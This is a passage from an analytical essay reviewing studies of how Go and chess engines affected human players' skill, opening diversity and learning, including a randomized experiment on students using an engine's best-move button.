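The younger players also moved closer to the engine's exact choices. The share of their moves that matched its first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points relative to older players, but the share that matched any of its top five rose by only 1.8 points. The share ranked second to fifth therefore fell by 1.3 points relative to older players, so some of the added first-choice moves replaced moves that the engine already rated among its best. Copying the engine would produce this pattern, but so would learning to see small differences between good moves.

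Comparing players by nationality gives a similar result. On a scale where China scores 100, Google searches for AlphaGo scored 92 in South Korea and 4 in Japan. An expert whom the researchers interviewed said interest was lower in Japan because the Japanese regard Go as an art form. According to the 2021 draft by Choi and colleagues, Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players. Japanese players also had some access to engines, so the comparison probably understates the full effect of access. But searches for AlphaGo do not measure how much players studied with Leela Zero, and the three countries may have differed in other ways after 2017.

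Choi and colleagues also looked at game results, which don't depend on an engine's evaluation of the moves. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for the players and their rankings, the researchers estimated the increase at 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves account for only 18.9% of that increase. The rest could come from better play later in the game, or from young players maturing while older ones declined.

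Players at every level improved. The weakest fifth reduced their average loss by up to 49.3% and the strongest tenth by up to 44.8%. Weaker players started with larger losses, so similar percentage reductions meant a larger improvement in points. If a weak player lost 3 points per move and a strong one lost 2, the first would improve by about 1.5 points and the second by about 0.9, shrinking the gap between them from 1 point to about 0.4. Stronger players used to have an advantage in study as well as talent because they discussed the latest strategies with one another. Now everyone can study with an engine that plays better than any of those players. Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports that this wider access has also helped more women climb the professional ranks.

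The strongest players' gain suggests they needed a teacher better than themselves. Choi and colleagues tested this with Crazy Stone, a Go program released in 2015, and found no improvement in professional play after it came out. They conclude that extra practice against a machine can't explain the later gains. But Crazy Stone's Elo rating was just below 2000, while the best human player's was about 3800. By the Elo formula, it would score about one point in 32,000 games against that player, so few professionals would have bothered to practise with it. The test rules out a benefit from very weak programs, but a program slightly weaker than a professional might be a useful training partner.

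### From study groups to the engine's first choice

In a 2021 interview that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo said engines had made the old habit of replaying and discussing games together "almost meaningless". A player can now look for the moves where the win rate drops. Shin considers a fall from 60% to 40% an error and a fall from 80% to 20% a critical mistake. He had been using an engine since 2017 to review positions and predict opponents' opening moves.

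Players in a study group had to defend their opinions in words, but the whole group could be wrong, and their openings hardly improved for 66 years. An engine identifies the better move far more reliably, but players have to work out the reason alone. Professionals who give up the group for an engine therefore gain accuracy but may lose practice in explaining moves to others.

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who train with KataGo every day and reproduce its moves instead of developing their own style. According to the website Live in the Future, Shin Jin-seo opens KataGo each morning, follows the blue spot that marks its first choice, and rearranges the stones to try to understand the move, which he compares to an ascetic practice. His moves in the Korean league match KataGo's first choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%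 for professionals.

Shin says that his rise to world number one coincided with a big improvement in KataGo around 2020. Mok Jin-seok, the head coach of South Korea's national team, told an interviewer quoted in Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo* that Shin absorbs AI moves better than other professionals. This may well be why he is the best player, but everyone else had the same program. The rate at which his moves match KataGo's can't settle the matter either, because a very strong player will find more of the program's moves without having studied them. Nobody in the league plays more like KataGo than Shin, but he chooses a different move more than six times in ten.

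Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, objects to learning by imitation even if it works. In the MIT Technology Review article that towforce quotes, he says that he learned Go as an art, and that it stops being one when players copy their moves from "an answer key". He has not rejected the machines. Two years earlier, in an essay on Google's blog, Lee (2024), *8 years later*, he called AlphaGo creative and described players around the world using it to look for new moves and ideas. A higher DQI would not answer his complaint, because a player who copies perfectly would score 100.

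## Did Go become more varied or more uniform?

If professionals all copy from the same answer key, as Lee Sedol complains, their games should grow more alike. After 2016 they also began to leave recorded sequences earlier. Games can depart sooner from past play and still grow more like one another. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that much of the dispute over AI and creativity comes from confusing novelty (how far an item departs from what came before) with diversity (how much the members of a set differ from one another).

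Suppose an archive holds five openings, A to E, and players add ten games in each of two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openings played | A A B B C C D D E F | G G G G G G A H I J |
| New openings | 1 (F) | 4 (G, H, I, J) |
| Share of the commonest | 20% | 60% |

Players invent one opening in the first year and four in the second, so novelty rises. Diversity falls, because six out of ten games in the second year begin the same way. If everybody plays opening G in the third year, there will be no new openings and no variety.

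### Eight moves in a corner

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), who also measured the gains over the first 30 moves, looked for this kind of convergence in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They studied standard patterns, which they define as the first eight moves that the two players make in turn in one corner. A good pattern leaves both players with equal chances when play moves elsewhere.

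Until the first strong public engine came out in February 2017, the four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of those played each year. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. The researchers also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns. In the made-up example, the index is the chance that two games picked independently have the same opening, and it rises from 0.18 in the first year to 0.40 in the second. For the professionals' corner patterns, it rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, the same change as going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

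One pattern accounts for most of the rise. Professionals almost never played it before 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7%. The square of that share is 0.035, which is about 70% of the new index if both figures come from the same year.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding that novel moves came sooner, because that study compared whole boards. Even if players used only three patterns in each corner, the four corners would allow 81 combinations, and players can switch between corners in many different orders.

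The best players converged most. In 2021, the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues compare these figures with 4.02% and 2.48% for the same patterns in 2003, when players had other favourites. The comparison therefore shows how thoroughly new patterns replaced old ones, but it is weak evidence that play became more concentrated.

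Choi and colleagues think top players adopted more of the engine's patterns because they understood them better. Another possible explanation is that top players studied more with engines. Professionals now spend less of their clock time on standard patterns and more on the later part of the game, which suggests that they prepare the patterns at home.

The study has no comparison group, but the patterns had been stable for about 15 years and changed just after the engine appeared, so engines are by far the most likely cause. It is less clear whether the change was a loss. The new patterns are better balanced than the old ones by the engine's win rates, and some of the old variety may have existed only because nobody knew which patterns were bad. Players lose nothing by dropping bad patterns, but if they also drop patterns that the engine rates as good as the ones they keep, they lose variety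 without gaining accuracy.

### The first two moves since 1600

A study of a much longer period found a different pattern. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Bret Beheim of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. He compared only the first two moves, one by each player, and treated rotated and mirrored boards as the same. Of 16,902 possible pairs, players used 256, and eight pairs cover 90% of the games. The first two moves are a reasonable measure of the opening, because when Beheim compared the first 50 moves of 6,000 games, the games fell into clusters that largely matched their first two moves.

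His measure of diversity is

diversity = e^(−Σ p ln p),

where p is the share of each opening and the sum runs over all of them. If players used eight openings equally often, the result would be 8. In the made-up example, it falls from 5.7 to 3.4. Recent years contain far more games than early ones, so Beheim repeatedly drew 100 games from each period to keep the comparison fair.

Diversity rose sharply in the early twentieth century, when young professionals in Japan tried out radical openings, and dropped after the Second World War. It recovered in the 1970s and early 1980s. From about 1985, one opening, in which the players take the 4-4 points of neighbouring corners, displaced many rarer ones. Diversity reached a low in 1996 and its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived.

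So the first two moves became slightly more varied just as the corner patterns became much more uniform. The first two moves show which corners the players have occupied, but not how they fight over them. DeepMind (2017) picked out the early 3-3 invasion as one of AlphaGo's most notable new ideas. The invader plays inside a corner where the opponent already has a stone on the 4-4 point, much earlier than was conventional. Every professional could adopt this invasion without changing a first or second move. Beheim followed games to the seventh move and found that the opening on neighbouring 4-4 points had gained many continuations between 1992 and 2015 and lost many of them after 2016, which is consistent with the convergence in the corners.

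Beheim also measured how quickly openings changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each period's mix of openings and the previous period's. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and grows as they differ. It spiked in 2018 and then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. The fall means that openings stopped changing so fast, not that players went back to their old ones. For example, if players switched from choosing opening A in 80% of games and B in 20% to the reverse, and stayed there, the divergence would jump in the period of the switch and then return to 0, even though the old mix never came back.

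Beheim's better reason for calling the effect of AI modest is that the main families of openings are the same as before. Engines trained by self-play, without human games, tend to play openings that people had already settled on. He adds that AlphaGo's play would have looked revolutionary in 1916.

The long decline before 2012 needs another explanation. Beheim used the record of who played whom to divide professionals into communities, and found that many small communities gave way to a few large ones as diversity fell. Openings were most varied in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now, and least varied when the population was largest. In a large, well-connected community, a promising idea reaches everyone quickly and crowds out the rest. But online play and searchable game archives arrived during the same decades, so we can't separate their effects from those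 of community size using one historical series.

### Boards with more left unsettled

Play has converged most in the opening. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) reports that professionals' agreement with an engine's recommended moves rose markedly after 2016, but much more slowly for moves after the 50th. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that in online chess, too, groups with more engine feedback played less varied openings.

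In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured strategic tension in professional games up to move 200. Strategic tension is how strongly the unsettled areas of a board depend on one another. A player can work out each fight separately when tension is low, but when it is high, a stone that rescues one group may weaken another across the board, so the player has to consider both.

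KataGo first estimates who will own each point at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The researchers then divide the board into groups of connected stones and contested zones, which are patches of empty points with no clear owner. They add a stone at a random empty point, get a new estimate, and record how far ownership has shifted at each group and zone. After several such trials, the link between two areas is

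link = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δ₁ × Δ₂| × √(E₁ × E₂) / 19.

The shifts in the two areas are Δ₁ and Δ₂, so the link is strong if shifts tend to occur in both in the same trials. The distance between the areas is d, and L is a length that shrinks as the board fills up. E₁ and E₂ depend on how many empty points each area touches or contains.

The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all the links, and it grows when many areas depend on one another at once. For example, four areas that form two separate pairs, each with a link of 1, have a tension of 1, but the tension is 3 if every area has a link of 1 to each of the other three.

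Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves and compared four-year periods from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games in each. Tension rose, and a straight line through the period averages accounts for 64% of the variation between them (R² = 0.643, p = 0.002). Since there are only twelve averages, we can infer little from the line about how much individual games differ.

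Professionals have also become more like engines on two measures, the average distance between consecutive moves and the number of captured stones. Those who have played since 2016 are close to Leela Zero and to KataGo playing against itself. Most of this change comes from an increase in captures. Modern professionals differ little from their predecessors in where they place their stones.

More tension doesn't mean more variety, because if every professional adopted the same complicated style, average tension would rise while the games grew more alike. The added tension does show that players who open in the same way can still reach difficult middle games.

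### Did engines teach it?

Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise in tension to learning from AI, but their timeline only partly fits this explanation. Tension was fairly level until 2007, began to climb after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. AlphaGo can explain the peak but not the start of the climb, which came eight years earlier.

The researchers point out that early programs such as Crazy Stone appeared at about that time. These programs probably didn't start the rise, since professional play did not improve even after a much later version of Crazy Stone was released in 2015. The cause may instead have been a change in who was playing. Each period's average covers different players, and the study doesn't follow individuals over time as Shin and colleagues did.

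Cerioli and colleagues argue that general improvement can't be the cause, because tension falls as skill rises. Their evidence comes from games by players ranked from near-beginner to strong amateur. But beginners produce tension by fighting at close quarters and losing many stones, which the researchers themselves distinguish from the whole-board coordination of professionals. Tension falls when beginners stop blundering, but it might rise when professionals get better at handling several fights, because they might leave more of them open.

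Similarity between human moves and an engine's is also weak evidence that people learned from engines, because players can move towards good play on their own. In the 300 years of games that *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* discusses, human moves were getting closer to a modern program's choices long before such programs existed. The sharp acceleration after 2017 and the peak in tension are harder to explain without engines.

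KataGo also computes the measure, so a bias in its ownership estimates could look like a change in human play. The researchers compared its estimates with Leela Zero's in 50 positions and found correlations mostly between 0.70 and 0.98. A bias specific to KataGo is therefore less likely, but both engines learned by playing themselves and could share a bias. The number of captured stones, which can be counted without an engine, also increased.

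The title also goes further than the data by saying that people have learned to *handle* complexity. In positions that were still open, professionals since 2016 lost more than three points of territory on 4.4% of their moves. The rate was 5–10% in the middle game and approached 15% around moves 170 to 190. We don't have the same figures for professionals before 2016, so we know that players face more complicated boards but not whether they handle them better.

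Engines probably added to a rise that was already under way. The evidence that they changed the corner patterns is much stronger, because those patterns had been stable until 2017 and people had almost never played the new favourite before.

### What uniform play would cost

Go players sometimes made their openings uniform without help from machines. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a popular eighth move that had a respectable record of wins, and it soon vanished from professional play. An engine has more authority than Go Seigen had, evaluates every move, and gives everyone much the same evaluation.

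Before engines, players learned which openings worked by playing different ones and comparing results. If nearly everyone plays the same pattern, they get few results for the alternatives. An engine can test those alternatives far more accurately, so the community loses little as long as the engine is right and the question is which move is objectively best. But if the engine misjudges a pattern, everyone who trained with it will share the mistake, and few people will play differently and win the games that could expose it. Uniform play also makes it harder to discover moves that score slightly worse but are hard for a person to answer, because players find those by trying them on each other.

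Experiments with groups of people suggest another disadvantage. According to Youngblood and colleagues, groups in which everyone can see everyone else's solutions quickly settle on one answer, which works well for easy problems. Partly connected groups keep more variety and reach complex innovations that fully connected groups never find. Professional Go once had separate communities in China, Japan and South Korea that met at international tournaments. Players who all consult the same few engines are in some ways like a fully connected group, even if they never meet.

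Machines can add to a community's variety too. In another experiment that Youngblood and colleagues describe, three artificial agents in the first generation of players introduced a strategy that only one person in 600 had found alone, and it survived through four later, all-human generations. The early 3-3 invasion entered Go in a similar way. But players who consult an engine every day also use it to decide which of their own ideas to abandon, and it rates those ideas only by whether they help to win. Beheim notes that engines don't account for elegance, excitement or mental fatigue. He compares Go with professional basketball and baseball, where statistical analysis has improved performance but narrowed the range of play and made the games somewhat worse for spectators.

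## Did chess computers and engines make chess players stronger?

Within about two years, Go players went from having no program worth consulting to having one that could beat anybody. In chess, the machines that people could buy improved over decades. In 1977 they played like amateurs. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the best of them were rated about 2710 in 2002 and 2872 in 2006, which was Magnus Carlsen's rating in 2019. They passed club players many years before they passed grandmasters, so no single date divides chess into a time before engines and a time after, and researchers have had to look for other comparisons.

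### Computers the Soviet Union did not have

During the Cold War, Western players could buy chess computers years before Soviet players could. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this difference to study more than 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977, and worldwide sales reached 1.4 million in 1981. Soviet industry produced nothing comparable, and from 1979 a Western embargo on electronics made imports almost impossible. Soviet players had to wait until about 1989 for chess computers.

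Before 1977 nobody had a chess computer, from 1977 to 1989 only Western players did, and afterwards both sides could get one. Suppose Western players gained 30 rating points between 1976 and 1985 and Soviet players of the same ages gained 20. Both figures include the effect of anything that helped both sides, such as better books, so the difference of 10 points is the estimated effect of the computers. If the computers helped, Soviet players should begin to catch up after 1989, once they have them too. This second test is useful because many other things could have made Western players improve faster after 1977, but few of them would also have stopped mattering in 1989.

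Gaessler and Piezunka's working paper, which gives the detailed results, estimates

rating = player's usual level + b × access + age effect + year effect,

where access is 1 if chess computers were on sale in the player's region that year and 0 if they were not. As in the study of Go openings by Shin and colleagues, the player's usual level keeps the arrival of stronger newcomers from looking like improvement.

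### Eleven rating points

The estimate of b is 11 Elo points, with a standard error of 3. By the Elo formula, a player who gains 11 points on a formerly equal opponent would be expected to score 51.6% instead of 50%. Year-by-year estimates show no systematic difference between the regions before 1977. The West then led until 1989, and the regions converged afterwards.

People who trained with a machine probably gained more than eleven points. The researchers knew where players lived but not whether they owned a computer. A 1987 market survey found that about one in six West German chess players had one. The share must have been higher among tournament players. If half of them owned a computer and the other half gained nothing, the average owner gained 22 points.

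Ratings also understate the gain, because they measure strength relative to other players. Only games against Soviet players could raise the Western average, and these made up fewer than one in five of the games in the study. In those games, access to computers raised a player's chance of winning by 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. If the extra wins would otherwise have been draws, the player's expected score rose by 3 percentage points, or about 21 rating points. If they would have been losses, it rose by 6 percentage points, or about 42 rating points.

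The moves themselves give weaker evidence. The average loss per move, as scored by Stockfish, fell by 0.36 centipawns, but the standard error was 0.30, so the true change could be zero. Gaessler and Piezunka also compared play with White and Black, because early machines always opened the same way with White, so people who trained with them preferred to take White themselves. Their play improved by 0.71 centipawns with White and 0.38 with Black, but this difference isn't statistically significant either. The researchers still think it rules out many explanations that have nothing to do with computers, but it is weak support for that conclusion.

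One such explanation is that chess became fashionable in the West after the American Bobby Fischer took the world title from the Soviet player Boris Spassky in 1972. Teenagers who took up the game because of him would have reached their best years just as the computers arrived. In 1989 Soviet players gained both computers and easier travel to Western tournaments. Fischer's influence and the easier travel could together produce much of the same pattern.

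### Who gained most

The machines overtook different players at different times, which allows a better test. Gaessler and Piezunka compared players in the same region and year, some rated below the strongest computer on sale and some above it. This comparison rules out anything that helped all Western players equally. Access to the computers raised the weaker group's ratings by about 40 points more than the stronger group's, and the difference grew as the machines got stronger. The effect shrank considerably when the researchers redid the analysis with the computers rated 250 or 500 points too high, which is what we would expect if the benefit depends on whether the machine can beat the player.

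The size of that effect is less certain than its existence. The researchers divided players into the two groups using the same year's rating that they were trying to explain, so a bad year could put a player in the weaker group. They also write that only players weaker than the machines benefited, but one version of the regression shows a gain of about 15 points for the stronger players too. A computer somewhat weaker than its owner may therefore have been of some use. The Go study of Crazy Stone could not test this possibility.

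Players with few people to practise against gained more from chess computers. The benefit of access was about a quarter smaller in countries where the number of chess events per player over the previous five years was one standard deviation higher. Players with access also entered fewer tournaments, presumably because the computers replaced some they had been using as practice. The Soviet Union had many strong players and trainers, which may be why it could do without chess computers for so long. Vladimir Kramnik, who later became world champion, grew up there without one.

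As in Go, weaker players seem to have caught up a little. Among players active throughout the 1980s, the standard deviation of ratings rose less in Western Europe (7 points) than in the Soviet Union (15 points).

### Mistakes that machines don't make

People who practise against other people often see the mistakes that tired players make, such as leaving a knight undefended or forgetting a threat from two moves ago, and they learn to look for them. Chess computers don't get tired. Many early models played like amateurs and made plenty of errors, but they made the same kinds of errors consistently. For instance, they would take a pawn whenever they couldn't calculate far enough to see the attack that followed. Somebody who trained against one might learn to set up that attack but still not notice when a human opponent left a knight undefended.

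Gaessler and Piezunka tested this on games between Western and Soviet players. They counted a move as a blunder if its centipawn loss was among the largest tenth. Their estimate for a player's chance of winning, leaving out the terms for player, age and year, is

chance of winning = 0.077 × Access + 0.324 × Blunder − 0.028 × Access × Blunder,

where Blunder is 1 if the opponent blundered. In percentage points, compared with a player who has no access and faces no blunder, this gives:

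| | No blunder by opponent | Blunder by opponent | Value of the blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 0 | +32.4 | 32.4 |
| Access | +7.7 | +37.3 | 29.6 |

An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points less for players with access to chess computers, or about one fewer win in every 36 games with such a blunder. The researchers conclude that machines are an imperfect substitute for human partners. They suggest that a training program might teach more if it occasionally made a human-looking mistake. *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, an article in INSEAD Knowledge, the magazine of Piezunka's business school, recommends combining machine training with practice against people.

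This is the study's best-known finding, but the evidence for it is weak. The standard error is 1.3 points, so the true difference could be close to zero. There is also a simpler explanation. Players with access won more often even when nobody blundered, so there were fewer games that a blunder could turn into wins. Suppose players without access won 30% of the games in which their opponent didn't blunder, and players with access won 37.7%. If a blunder adds 32.4 points for players without access, it turns 46% of the games they would not have won into wins. The same 46% adds only 28.8 points for players with access. The blunder is then worth 3.6 points less to them, which is more than the observed difference, even though both groups are equally good at punishing it.

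The computer owners still beat people who blunder 4.9 percentage points more often than players without access did. If the researchers are right about the cause, the owners were dependent only in the narrow sense that, although stronger overall, they were worse at one part of the game than they would have been if they had gained the same strength from human partners.

### Forty years of top-level play

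A world champion could learn little from the home computers of the 1980s. *Computers and chess masters* examines how later engines affected the best players. It follows the world's top 20 from 1985 to 2021, along with the 20 best players under 20 and the 20 best over 65. The researchers used Stockfish 16 to score 11.6 million moves, half by these players and half by their opponents. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level know by heart, and everything after move 60.

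The top 20 players played at about the same level until the mid-1990s, improved until the early 2010s, levelled off, and then declined considerably in 2020 and 2021. A statistical search found no sudden breaks in their accuracy. The juniors' accuracy did jump around 1999, when the internet and computers powerful enough to run a strong engine were both spreading.

Top players improved only slightly. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of their moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose by about two percentage points, which is less than one extra matching move in a 40-move game. Earlier work by Strittmatter and colleagues had found a rise of more than eight points, but only for world champions and their opponents, a group so small that each player's strength greatly affects the average.

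It is hard to say how much of the two points came from engines. The accuracy of the top 20 has a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best engine on sale, but any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate, and home internet use would probably correlate with accuracy about as strongly. Large databases of games also became easy to get in those years, which let talented children in countries with little chess tradition, such as Carlsen in Norway, study the best players' games. Unlike the Go research, the study doesn't adjust for individual players, so part of the rise may come from new people replacing old ones in the top 20.

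The timing doesn't settle whether engines made players stronger. The top players began to improve in the mid-1990s, several years before the engines on sale could match them. Engines came too late to start the rise as stronger opponents, but they may already have helped by testing players' analysis, because an engine can find a tactical oversight in a grandmaster's analysis long before it is the better player overall. Engines can have contributed at most two points over those fifteen years, unless something else was lowering accuracy. The researchers mention faster time limits and online play during the pandemic as possible reasons for the later decline in 2020 and 2021.

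The record for youngest grandmaster shows a similar pattern. It fell from 15 years and 4 months in 1991 to 12 years and 7 months in 2002, while engines were still catching up with the world's best players. It has fallen by only three months since, though engines are now far stronger than those players. *Beyond Pieces*, an analysis of 1,204 historical matches, also finds that precision has risen, especially since the 1990s. It offers a correlation of −0.85 between precision and centipawn loss as evidence of improvement, but the two measure nearly the same thing.

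### What AlphaZero added

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without human games and beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins and 72 draws. DeepMind published ten of its games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later, and a book with further games and analysis came out in January 2019. In June 2019 Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and said that his playing style had become very different.

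Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied AlphaZero's influence on chess players in a paper whose abstract the economist Tyler Cowen reproduces in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022). They treat the program's appearance as an outside shock and claim the first causal evidence that a machine working without human examples can produce ideas that people then learn. They find that "at least" Carlsen, the player with the highest rating in history, adopted new ideas from AlphaZero, and add that others may have too. *Diversifying AI* (2023) goes beyond this one-player finding when it cites the paper for the statement that AlphaZero has influenced the style of professional players in general.

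The main idea Cowen has seen is to push the h-pawn, the pawn at the edge of the board on the side where the king usually shelters. Players used to be wary of this because it can weaken their own king, but AlphaZero often marched the pawn far up the board, where it hems in the enemy king for the rest of the game. The queen also turned out to be useful in the corner, on a1, more often than people thought. Finally, AlphaZero's games restored the reputation of early twentieth-century openings such as the Queen's Gambit. Cowen notes that weaker players had always been fond of some of these moves, perhaps for the wrong reasons, so part of what players learned from AlphaZero was when they work.

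Carlsen adopted the new style quickly, but it is less clear that it made him better. From July 2018 to October 2020 he gave up material for long-term activity more readily than before, and he played a record 125 games against top-level opponents without losing. He won 42 and drew 83, a score of 66.8%. Under the Elo formula, that is the expected score for a player rated 121 points above the opposition, so it would be a normal result for Carlsen, rated 2872 in 2019, against opponents averaging about 2750. According to *Computers and chess masters*, his moves in 2018 and 2019 were among his most accurate, but less accurate than those he played in 2012 and 2013.

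A style that is hard for people to play against can win more games without raising accuracy. Still, the accuracy of Carlsen and the top 20 gives no sign that AlphaZero and its successors raised the standard of play. Cowen thinks the gains are real but barely noticeable, and smaller than those players would get from basic endgame study with an ordinary engine.

This is very different from Go, where play improved within months of the first strong public program. Before 2016 the best Go program was far weaker than the professionals. In chess, the best engines were already about 200 rating points stronger than any person before AlphaZero. Chess players had been using engines to correct their mistakes for years, and had fewer left to correct.

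### More draws at the same ratings

Players below the elite may have had more to gain from the new engines. Stockfish, a free program that runs on an ordinary laptop, added neural networks with version 12 in September 2020. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) examined 3.9 million tournament games from March 2015 to November 2023 in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*. About 24% of games ended in a draw before the pandemic and about 28% from September 2021 on, while ratings hardly changed. When the same two players met again with the same colours, they also drew about four percentage points more often.

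Stronger players draw more often. Before the pandemic, two players rated 1700 drew 27% of their games and two players rated 2300 drew 40%. A general improvement could therefore increase draws without changing ratings. If two equal players win four games each and draw two, both score 5 out of 10. If both improve and now win three each and draw four, both still score 5, and their ratings don't change. In Go, where draws are very rare, the same improvement would not be visible in the results.

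The researchers then worked out which earlier rating would have produced the later results. The answer is

earlier rating = 560 + 0.792 × later rating.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that a player rated 2000 after the pandemic drew as often as a player rated 2144 did before it, and a player rated 1700 as often as one rated 1906. They estimated these equivalent ratings from draws alone, but the ratings also account for more than 90% of the change in wins for White and for Black. They interpret this pattern as a sign that players at all levels adopted better engines and that weaker players gained most.

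Players may plausibly have gotten stronger, but it is doubtful that Stockfish 12 was the cause. It was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor, which already beat a 1700-rated player every time. The researchers argue that people had distrusted engines in slow, closed positions but stopped after 2020. This change might help a grandmaster, but it is hard to believe that it raised a club player's rating by 206 points.

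The pandemic could also explain these figures. Tournament play shrank for eighteen months, so ratings had little chance to adjust, while people kept playing at home. If most of them came back stronger than their ratings, and the weakest had improved most, the figures would look the same, even for repeated pairs. Engines may have helped people improve at home, but so would thousands of extra online games against other people. The number of draws could also have risen without better play, if players chose quieter openings or agreed to draws sooner. The data contain results but no moves, so we can't check this from them.

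### Memory, surprise and shuffled pieces

Engines also changed how strong players draw. Two grandmasters who have checked the same opening with the same program can play from memory until they reach an equal position, which the engine scores at 0.00, without either making a decision. A player who wants to win then has to leave the engine's best line on purpose, as Praggnanandhaa did at the 2024 Candidates.

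Such a surprise often weakens the player's position only slightly. On the Lichess curve for human games, a move that loses 20 centipawns in an equal position lowers the win percentage from 50% to 48.2%. If the unprepared opponent later gives away 50 centipawns, which *Computers and chess masters* would call an inaccuracy, the percentage rises to 52.8%. The surprise makes up for the initial loss if it makes a mistake of that size about 40 percentage points more likely. It works best once, because the next opponent will have looked it up with an engine. Players therefore need a steady supply of new surprises, and they use the engine to check that the moves are only slightly wrong.

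Some of the new generation train for the part of the game that their preparation doesn't cover. In *The Grandmasters Who Never Read a Chess Book*, Fraser describes an interview with Roman Vidonyak, who trains the grandmaster Javokhir Sindarov. They work at a board without a computer, eight hours a day for 10 to 14 days. This shows that a player who grew up with engines may still see a reason to train without them, though one trainer's method can't show that engines weaken unaided calculation. Experiments with learners can address that question more directly.

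A more drastic remedy is to make the preparation useless by shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game. Fischer proposed this form of chess, and Carlsen and other leading players now promote it as Freestyle chess, which has had its own tour since 2025. The two bishops must stand on squares of different colours, which allows 4 × 4 arrangements. The queen then has 6 free squares, and the two knights can occupy the remaining 5 in 10 ways. The king must stand between the rooks, so the last 3 squares can be filled in only one way. That makes 4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions. Besides having to remember the preparation for all of them, a player who spent two hours on each with an engine would need 1,920 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

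Shuffling the pieces takes away most of the moves that a player can learn by heart, though engines are still superhuman and players can still use one to study the game afterwards. If researchers scored the same grandmasters in both standard and shuffled chess, the difference in their accuracy in the opening would give a rough idea of how much of it comes from memory.

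## Does engine help build a learner's skill or replace it?

The studies of Go professionals and Cold War chess players had to compare years, countries and soldiers, because no researcher had decided who would train with a machine. Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD ran a randomized experiment with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. They had more than 200 chess club members train with an engine for 12 weeks and gave some of them, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move. Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that students with the button improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those without it.

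### A button that reveals the best move

According to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, Glessmer's blog post about the researchers' paper, there were 216 students. All had trained at a club for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They practised at home, on top of their usual lessons, and their coaches reminded them to. Each received $10 for taking part and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

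According to the project's web page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, students played against an engine set to their own level. At critical positions, the program alerted them that there was an optimal move, without revealing it. After they moved, the program either confirmed their choice or showed the missed move and explained why it mattered. Both groups got these alerts and corrections, but students in one group could also press the button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

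Suppose a student can win a rook by first giving up a knight. Students in both groups know from the alert that there is something to find. A student without the button has to search for the sacrifice, and sees it afterwards if they miss it. A student with the button can search too, or press the button and play the move it shows. Both students will have seen the sacrifice by the end, but the one with the button may not have searched for it.

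The researchers then tested both groups without help. The students with the button had improved by 30% and the others by 64%, but these percentages depend on the scale. If a student starts by finding the best move in 25 of 100 positions, a 64% gain takes them to 41 and a 30% gain to 32 or 33. Counted as mistakes, the same progress is a fall from 75 to 59 (21%) or to 67 or 68 (10%). The figures therefore don't mean that one group became two thirds stronger at chess, and nobody can convert them into Elo points. The comparison between the groups is safer, because the students with the button gained less than half as much on either count. The gap was still there when the researchers tested the students again weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Hamsa Bastani's business school.

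Students with the button became dependent in the sense defined at the start, even though they also became better players than they had been.

The researchers assigned nobody to train without an engine. They compared the participants with students who did not take part and had no access to the platform, and Glessmer reports that these students learned less than either group. But people who sign up for 12 weeks of extra training are probably keener than those who don't, and the participants also played extra games and had money at stake. The experiment is good evidence that the button slowed learning, but it doesn't show whether students learn more by training with an engine than by practising for the same hours without one.

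### Why the button cost so much

In the first week, students with the button pressed it about five times a game. By week 12 they were pressing it 11 times a game, or once every three to four moves. At first, the engine's help made them play much better in training games than the students without the button. But the students without it improved steadily, and by the end they played about as well alone as the first group did with the engine's help.

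INSEAD Knowledge gives two reasons for the slower learning. One is that the button replaced the students' own effort on problems that were difficult but within reach. Requests for help on these problems account for the loss, while requests on trivial or hopeless ones made little difference. This makes sense, because students don't need practice on trivial positions and would not have found the move in hopeless ones. The researchers assigned the button at random, but the students decided when to press it. Those who give up early on solvable problems may learn slowly for other reasons too, so the finding about which requests mattered is less certain than the difference between the groups.

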